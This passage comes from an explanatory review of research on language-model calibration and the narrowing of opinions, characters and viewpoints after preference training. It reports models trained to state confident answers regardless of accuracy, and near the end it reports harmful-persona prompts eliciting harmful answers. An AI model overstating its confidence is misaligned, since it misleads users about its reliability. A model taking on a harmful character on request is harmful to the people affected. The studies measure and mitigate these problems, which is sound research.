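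A model can also avoid wrong answers by saying "I don't know", but common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for it, so even a 5% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. Guessing with 80% confidence then loses a point on average, while answering with 95% confidence gains half a point. This scoring would reward a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, but it wouldn't make the model's correct answers more varied.

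### Confidence in words

Many companies don't release token probabilities, so users have to prompt a model for a confidence estimate. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that in several closed RLHF models, the confidence expressed in the output text was better calibrated than the token probabilities. Results for the Llama 2 chat model were mixed, and changing the form of the request sometimes changed calibration drastically. Still, a tuned model can evidently keep usable information about its reliability after its token probabilities have become too extreme.

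Preference training can also distort stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality. Reinforcement learning then trains a model to state high confidence. The paper proposes either training the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached or adjusting the reward according to the stated confidence. Both methods reduced calibration error.

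Later models are still often overconfident. Scale reports results for several OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis.

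| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1, Humanity's Last Exam | 93% | 8.0% |
| o3, Humanity's Last Exam | 55% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, questions with clean evidence | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Frontier model, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The improvement from o1 to o3 came more from lower stated confidence than from higher accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence range, so users could barely use its confidence to find the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found expected calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models it tested. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly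 calibrated at its highest confidence level but poorly calibrated at some lower ones.

No temperature can correct the model's forecasts for the conjectures. The model gave every one at least a 50% chance, and raising the temperature moves a two-way forecast toward 50% but never past it. Nine were solved, so the average forecast should have been about 10%. The forecasts still partly separated solved conjectures from unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave a chance in the 80s, but only two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60%.

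Token probabilities can be much worse calibrated. When *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had models judge social-science research, the average ECE was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.63 for GPT-5.5, far above that of smaller models fine-tuned for the task. If all of that error was overconfidence, GPT-5.2 was right at most about 30% of the time and GPT-5.5 at most about 37%, so the figures reflect a hard task as well as bad calibration. None of these results for current models includes their base models, so they show that overconfidence persists but not how much of it comes from preference training.

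### Repairing calibration

When a base model is available, it can serve as the reference for calibrating a tuned model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts the tuned model's confidence to match the base model's on questions where the two give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With a small base model from another company, this cut GPT-4o's ECE on multiple-choice questions from 21% to 7%. For a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO, the ECE fell from 25% to 5%.

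Other methods change the model itself. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds a penalty for calibration error to a further round of fine-tuning, and *Know When You're Wrong* follows reinforcement learning with more SFT. Developers can also reward honest stated confidence directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method, ReDoubt, that first trains a model for accuracy and then for confidence, using a log score. If the model is right with probability $p$ and states a confidence of $c$, its expected reward is

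$$p \ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

This is highest when $c$ equals $p$. A model that is right 70% of the time earns −0.61 on average if it states 70%, and −1.39 if it states 99%. (ReDoubt limits the score, since a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% would otherwise cost an infinite amount.)

Log loss is used again here, this time as a reward, but it scores only the probability the model states. A model could get the highest possible score by giving the same answer every time and correctly adding that it is 70% sure. This is close to what Christiano wanted from an assistant that answers "Probably", but the reward would leave the model's stories and jokes as repetitive as before.

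## Whether other characters and viewpoints are lost

A model that always gives the same opinion may still argue well for the opposite one when a user asks it to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of narrowing. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at taking on a perspective when the prompt does ask for it. A narrow default can be harmless, as when an assistant suggests recipes with animal products until it is told that the user is vegan.

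The character account of 2022 implies that tuning only changes which character a model writes as. If so, the right prompt should bring the other characters back. Low variety among answers to a neutral prompt is consistent with this account, but also with a model that has lost every other character.

### Opinions given by default

An early study of default opinions used some of the same models as janus. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models. They read off the probability that each model gave to each answer and compared it with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ possible answers, the score is

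$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives average scores for two base models (ada and davinci), the FeedME model and the RLHF model.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
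| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base models are closest to moderates and the tuned models to liberals. But text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group, including liberals. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, and few groups of people are that unanimous.

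The score depends on how widely a model spreads its answers as well as on what it knows about people's opinions. Suppose people's answers on a four-point scale split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that knows nothing about their opinions and gives each answer 25% of the time scores 0.83, while one that correctly identifies the most popular answer and always gives it scores only 0.67. This may be why ada, a far smaller model than davinci, has the best scores in the table. The lower scores after tuning are good evidence that tuned models concentrate their answers by default, but weak evidence about how much they know about other people's opinions.

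Santurkar and colleagues also tried steering the models, for instance by telling them to pretend to be a Democrat. Most models moved only modestly toward the opinions of the group named in the prompt. Groups that all the models represented badly, such as Mormons and widowed people, were still badly represented even with steering.

### Simulated populations

Social scientists have since tried to use language models in place of survey respondents, which requires the simulated people to disagree about as much as real ones do. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested this with questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and measured the ratio of the spread of a model's answers to the spread of people's answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 1.22, meaning its answers varied somewhat more than people's. Supervised fine-tuning with the Tulu recipe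 lowered the ratio to about 0.59, and the preference stage then raised it by 0.05. The base model's answers were also closer to the human distribution than those of any other model in the main comparison.

Most of the loss of spread occurred during SFT, as in the Olmo 3 models. SFT improved the model's accuracy at predicting individual answers by only 0.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the survey itself did improve accuracy, but the most accurate model had only half the human spread. One run of reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 9.1 points and left a spread of 0.21.

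Accurate prediction and realistic variety are different goals, even for a model with no preference training. Suppose the facts in a persona, such as age and country, explain a quarter of the variance in people's answers. If a model gives its best numerical estimate for each persona, its answers will have half the standard deviation of the human ones, because the estimates leave out the variation that the persona doesn't explain. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found this kind of narrowing in ordinary supervised prediction models as well as in language models. A narrow simulated population is therefore not always a sign of mode collapse.

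The same work tested models edited to remove their alignment training, which is called abliteration. The spread of answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level in OpenAI's gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in Google's Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 result counts against the idea that safety training always narrows opinions. Abliteration doesn't undo the rest of post-training, so these results are not a comparison with base models.

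*SimBench* (2025) found that base models tended to simulate people's answers more accurately on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models tended to do better on questions where most people agree. Some of this pattern would appear even if neither kind of model had any information about a particular question, because a flat distribution of answers is close to the truth when people are divided and a sharp one can be close when they agree.

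A model can also accurately describe how opinions are distributed without being able to reproduce that distribution in its own answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls these abilities estimation and emulation, and cites earlier work in which models described opinion distributions more accurately than they produced them through sampling. Asking a tuned model what percentage of people hold a view may therefore work better than asking it for the views of a hundred simulated people.

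### Noise and real differences between people

Simulated people can give different answers without having distinct points of view. If each one answers at random, answers will vary a lot across the group, but they will also vary a lot when one person is asked the same question repeatedly. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate this noise from stable differences between individuals.

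In one experiment, researchers twice asked 150 simulated people for the color they most associated with each of 199 words. For every word, the researchers compared the distance between one person's two colors with the distance between different people's colors. If everybody shares the same associations, the two distances should be about equal. Real people are more consistent with themselves than with one another, and no model came close to their average score of 15.8 for this difference.

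The researchers compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, where one model in each pair had preference training and the other did not. Preference training was associated with a reduction of about 0.5 in the color score, though one pair based on Gemma was an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. The reduction is small compared with the gap between the models and people.

In the other experiment, simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for simulated populations by about 0.08, and only a few models without such training reached the human level. Two simulated people often disagreed at least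 as much as two real people, but their disagreements seldom formed distinct concepts.

How the researchers created the simulated people also matters. Some prompts described a person's race, gender, age, home town and job, while others began with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, either intact or with its words scrambled. These sentences increased diversity more than the descriptions did. If the models had been taking on different characters, the descriptions should have worked best.

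These results can't show what the models lost between base training and the assistant stage. Only one of the five pairs included a base model, and Murthy and colleagues left out its results because too many of its answers were invalid. Most of the comparisons are between two tuned models, so they measure only what preference training added.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested whether models write different stories when asked to write as different authors, a question closer to the simulator view. The prompts combined an author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation with a type of story and an intended reader. Three OpenAI models wrote 4,374 stories in total, and a program sorted them by topic.

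The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, reused the same material whoever the author was supposed to be. Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred, and one topic in its stories consisted of the words "kofi, tree, village, man". The program found no coherent topic in most of the two older models' stories.

Hamilton attributes the repetition to too much alignment training, which may be right. But text-davinci-003, one of the older models, had also been through RLHF and didn't show the same repetition, so the extra tuning for conversation that gpt-3.5-turbo received is a likelier cause than RLHF alone. All three models were tuned, so here too there is no base model for comparison. Topic is also an imperfect guide to authorship, since two very different people can tell a folktale about a village.

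### Training models toward one side

All these studies used finished models whose training differed in many ways. Dierking and colleagues trained the models themselves and took measurements during training. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. The questions cover six dimensions. One is attitude to uncertainty, tested for example by asking whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Others include individualism against loyalty to a group, and deference to authority against equal standing.

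For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 runs per model and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Not every run started from a base model, since GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

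They tested each model with three kinds of prompt. The first was neutral and measured the model's default answer. The second described one side as a principle and instructed the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both sides when instructed to. The third also described one side, but asked only which answer matched it. This recognition test was meant to separate models that can't identify the opposing side's answer from models that can identify it but don't give it when instructed to.

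The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on the test questions. The last column comes from a later experiment that started with the models in the middle column. In the free-form tests, the model answered in its own words and a judge model rated the answer from 1 to 7. A 4 is neutral, and a 7 is fully on the trained side in the default tests or the requested side in the steering tests.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
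|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering, both sides averaged | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

(The starting values for the defaults are neutral because each dimension has one run in each direction, so any initial leaning cancels out.)

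One-sided SFT produced both kinds of narrowing. The models learned to choose the trained side even when told to do the opposite, although the training data contained no instructions to ignore principles. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which the training did not cover, so the models learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The models' default answers changed sooner than their steerability did. Under SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. Llama 3.1 could still be steered to either side on 27% of questions after 48 training steps, and on 0.7% after 1,314 steps.

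DPO separated the two effects more clearly. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained side by default at every value of β. (β here is the coefficient on the KL penalty; the paper uses β for its reciprocal.) But steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. So if the KL penalty is strong enough, a model can almost always take one side by default and still adopt the opposing view when steered.

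The RLHF results are harder to interpret. With the penalty β at 0.2, models chose the trained side 52% of the time by default, which is hardly a change, but at 0.02 they chose it 90% of the time. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell at every setting, and faster with a weaker penalty. In free-form answers, however, models trained with some of the strongest penalties were the hardest to steer. Many of these models had also stopped answering properly. With β at 0.1, they gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, and about 31% of their free-form answers were unusable. Some of the apparent loss of steerability may therefore be general damage to the model.

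The SFT results are more reliable. Six of the 12 final SFT models still put at least 80% of the probability on the answer letters, and none of those six could follow both sides on more than 0.9% of questions.

### What the models could still do in their own words

Steerability held up much better when the models could answer freely. After 1,314 steps, Llama 3.1 almost never chose the opposing answer from a pair. When told to take the opposing side in its own words, it scored 4.89 on average, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of neutral. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability stayed high through most of training and fell only at the last two checkpoints. Since people mostly use assistants in free text, they would notice a smaller change than the drop from 88% to 0.9% suggests.

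The 11% recognition score is worse than guessing, since a model that answered at random would match both sides correctly on about 25% of questions. To score that low, a model must often pick the same answer whichever side the prompt describes. Dierking and colleagues conclude that when steering fails, the model usually also cannot recognize the opposing answer. The models may instead have learned to pick the trained answer from any pair that looked like the training questions. The free-form results fit this explanation well, because a model that could no longer tell the sides apart should also have struggled to argue for the opposing one.

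The researchers also tested whether more training could restore steerability. They trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Steerability returned to 95% after a few updates, even though none of the new examples told the model to follow a principle. By default, the models still took the trained side 90% of the time.

The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, as the researchers point out, so some of the gain may come from practice with a similar task. The models may also have learned something new, since their final recognition score of 94% is well above the 76% they started with. But the quick recovery on untrained topics, in free-form answers as well, would be surprising if the earlier training had destroyed the models' knowledge of the opposing view. More probably, the knowledge was still there and the models had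 stopped using it. (Results differed between runs. In one of them, the default returned to the other side on 65% of questions, and another produced few valid free-form answers.)

A smaller replication with real political opinions gave weaker results. It used Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Before training, the model already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the questions and could be steered both ways on only 46%. One-sided SFT lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so the two did not decline together here. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%.

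The biggest limitation is that the training was deliberately artificial. Each model learned from a single set of questions on which one side was always right, while companies train assistants on many tasks with many aims. The researchers didn't intend to describe commercial models, and they ran each setting only once. They do cite some evidence from released models, though. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

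### Choosing how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's default. A developer specifies a target $q$ for how often each view $s$ should appear, and training charges the model for departing from it. If $\gamma$ is the weight of this charge and $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ gives the shares under ordinary RLHF, the optimal shares are

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

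In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.5 and β at 0.1, ordinary RLHF favors one of two views by 594 to 1. With an even target and $\gamma$ at 1, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1. If each view earns a constant reward, the ratio approaches $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, as the KL penalty weakens, while under ordinary RLHF it would grow without limit.

This changes only how often each view appears. Answers that express the same view occur in exactly the same proportions relative to each other as under ordinary RLHF, so a model could alternate between two opinions and still word each one the same way every time.

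The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a judge model to place answers on a seven-point scale. It pools the answers to all relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always giving one side's answer to some questions and the other side's to the rest.

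The researchers tried this on two pairs of dimensions, rewarding answers on one dimension and setting a target for the other. In one run, the share of rewarded answers on competitive achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on deference to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because fewer answers were neutral. These results show that a developer can reward one value and still influence the balance of views on another. The researchers leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability for later work.

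### Characters that stay within reach

Ordinary assistants can still play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager, ghost and leviathan. For each role they collected 1,200 answers, kept those that expressed the role well enough, and averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing text) over those answers. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

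The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, running from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to one end of this direction but somewhere in the middle of the other main directions. So tuning seems to have placed the assistant in one region of a larger space of characters, which agrees with Anthropic's persona selection model.

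One of the three models, Gemma 2, has a public base version. When the researchers ran the tuned model's answers through it, they found directions nearly identical to those in the tuned model. This suggests that the tuned model inherited its way of distinguishing characters from base training. But because the tuned model wrote the answers, the comparison can't reveal characters that it no longer writes. The map has the same limitation, because the researchers dropped answers that didn't express the role.

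An experiment with steering provides better evidence. Told to be an economist and then asked where it came from, Qwen 3 answered that Alibaba had developed it. The researchers then pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the main direction, without any further training, and it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A single added direction can't teach a model how an economist might describe a childhood in Brazil. The model must already have been able to write as a human economist, and its assistant identity had been getting in the way. (Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose, whatever the role.)

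Prompts and conversation alone can move a model away from the assistant character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant when discussing code but drifted away when the user was emotionally distressed or asked about the model's own nature. Prompts that assigned a harmful character got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant, and they treat this as a safety problem. Keeping activations within the assistant's normal range reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on standard tests.

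These results may offer only limited reassurance about lost variety, because a model passes this kind of test if a judge can recognize the character, and a caricature is easy to recognize. Reproducing the answers of a thousand real economists in the right proportions is much harder.

### Predicting text by other people

A more demanding test is to predict what other people wrote. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, new BBC articles and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models predicted every kind of text worse, as measured by log loss, even the assistant conversations, which were closest to their tuning data.

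Overconfidence alone would raise the log loss, so the researchers also ran a test that depends only on the order in which a model ranks possible words. The model had to guess the last word of a story passage, starting with the word it ranked most likely.

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7 billion, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
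| 70 billion, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The larger RLHF model's first guess was correct almost as often as its base model's, but it needed more guesses on average. RLHF therefore mostly worsened the ranking of less likely words, which changing the temperature cannot fix because it leaves their order unchanged. To represent unusual authors, a model needs continuations that only a few writers would choose.

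The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary text, and the RLHF models still performed worse. Recovery was quick in the CDEval experiments, but choosing between two described values is much easier than predicting every word of an article. The result shows that the lost skill is not easy to restore, though longer training might still work.

When continuing text by people, however, the RLHF models left slightly more tokens with a non-negligible probability than the base models did, so they were not uniformly narrow. When continuing their own text, they gave their top token an average probability of almost 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models. This resembles the attractors in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and Li and colleagues found something similar across whole answers. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that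 both kinds of model used equally varied n-grams. The most common run of ten tokens still appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers on average. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and the end, so answers that had diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

Li and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is fundamental. Predicting roughly what it will write later helps a model produce a long, coherent answer, but this is possible only if its own future text is predictable. To predict other people's text well, a model has to spread probability over many continuations wherever that text is unpredictable. With a fixed amount of capacity, getting better at one task should make a model worse at the other.

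The argument explains why an assistant should narrow its output when answering a question, but not why the same model should get worse at continuing a BBC article, where the context makes the task clear. Limited capacity could be the reason, but so could forgetting, since RLHF gives a model little practice at predicting articles. Researchers could test the claim by giving an RLHF model regular practice at predicting ordinary text, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and measuring how much of the decline remains.

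### Erased, unlikely or hard to reach

Preference training reliably makes other characters unlikely by default, but the evidence suggests it does not erase them. Changing a model's activations can bring them out without any new training, and a short round of recognition training restored an opposing view that had almost vanished from multiple-choice answers.

How hard other characters and viewpoints are to call up depends partly on how unlikely training has made them. In one of the CDEval experiments, the reward model scored the trained answer about 0.42 higher than the opposing one. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds against the opposing answer by about 8, which a prompt could offset with three bits of evidence. With β at 0.01, the factor is $e^{42}$, which would take about 61 bits to offset. If the same shift applied after an instruction to give the opposing answer, even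 a very explicit instruction might not overcome it. The opposing answer would still be possible in both cases, but a user of the second model could reasonably say that the view was gone.

How accurately tuned models portray other people is a separate problem, and the evidence of loss there is stronger. Tuned models are bad at ranking the less likely words that other people might use, and their simulated populations are often too uniform or vary without forming distinct points of view. A tuned model can probably still give a novelist a convincing zealot, but a base model is worth testing first for a pollster who needs a thousand simulated voters to disagree as real voters do.
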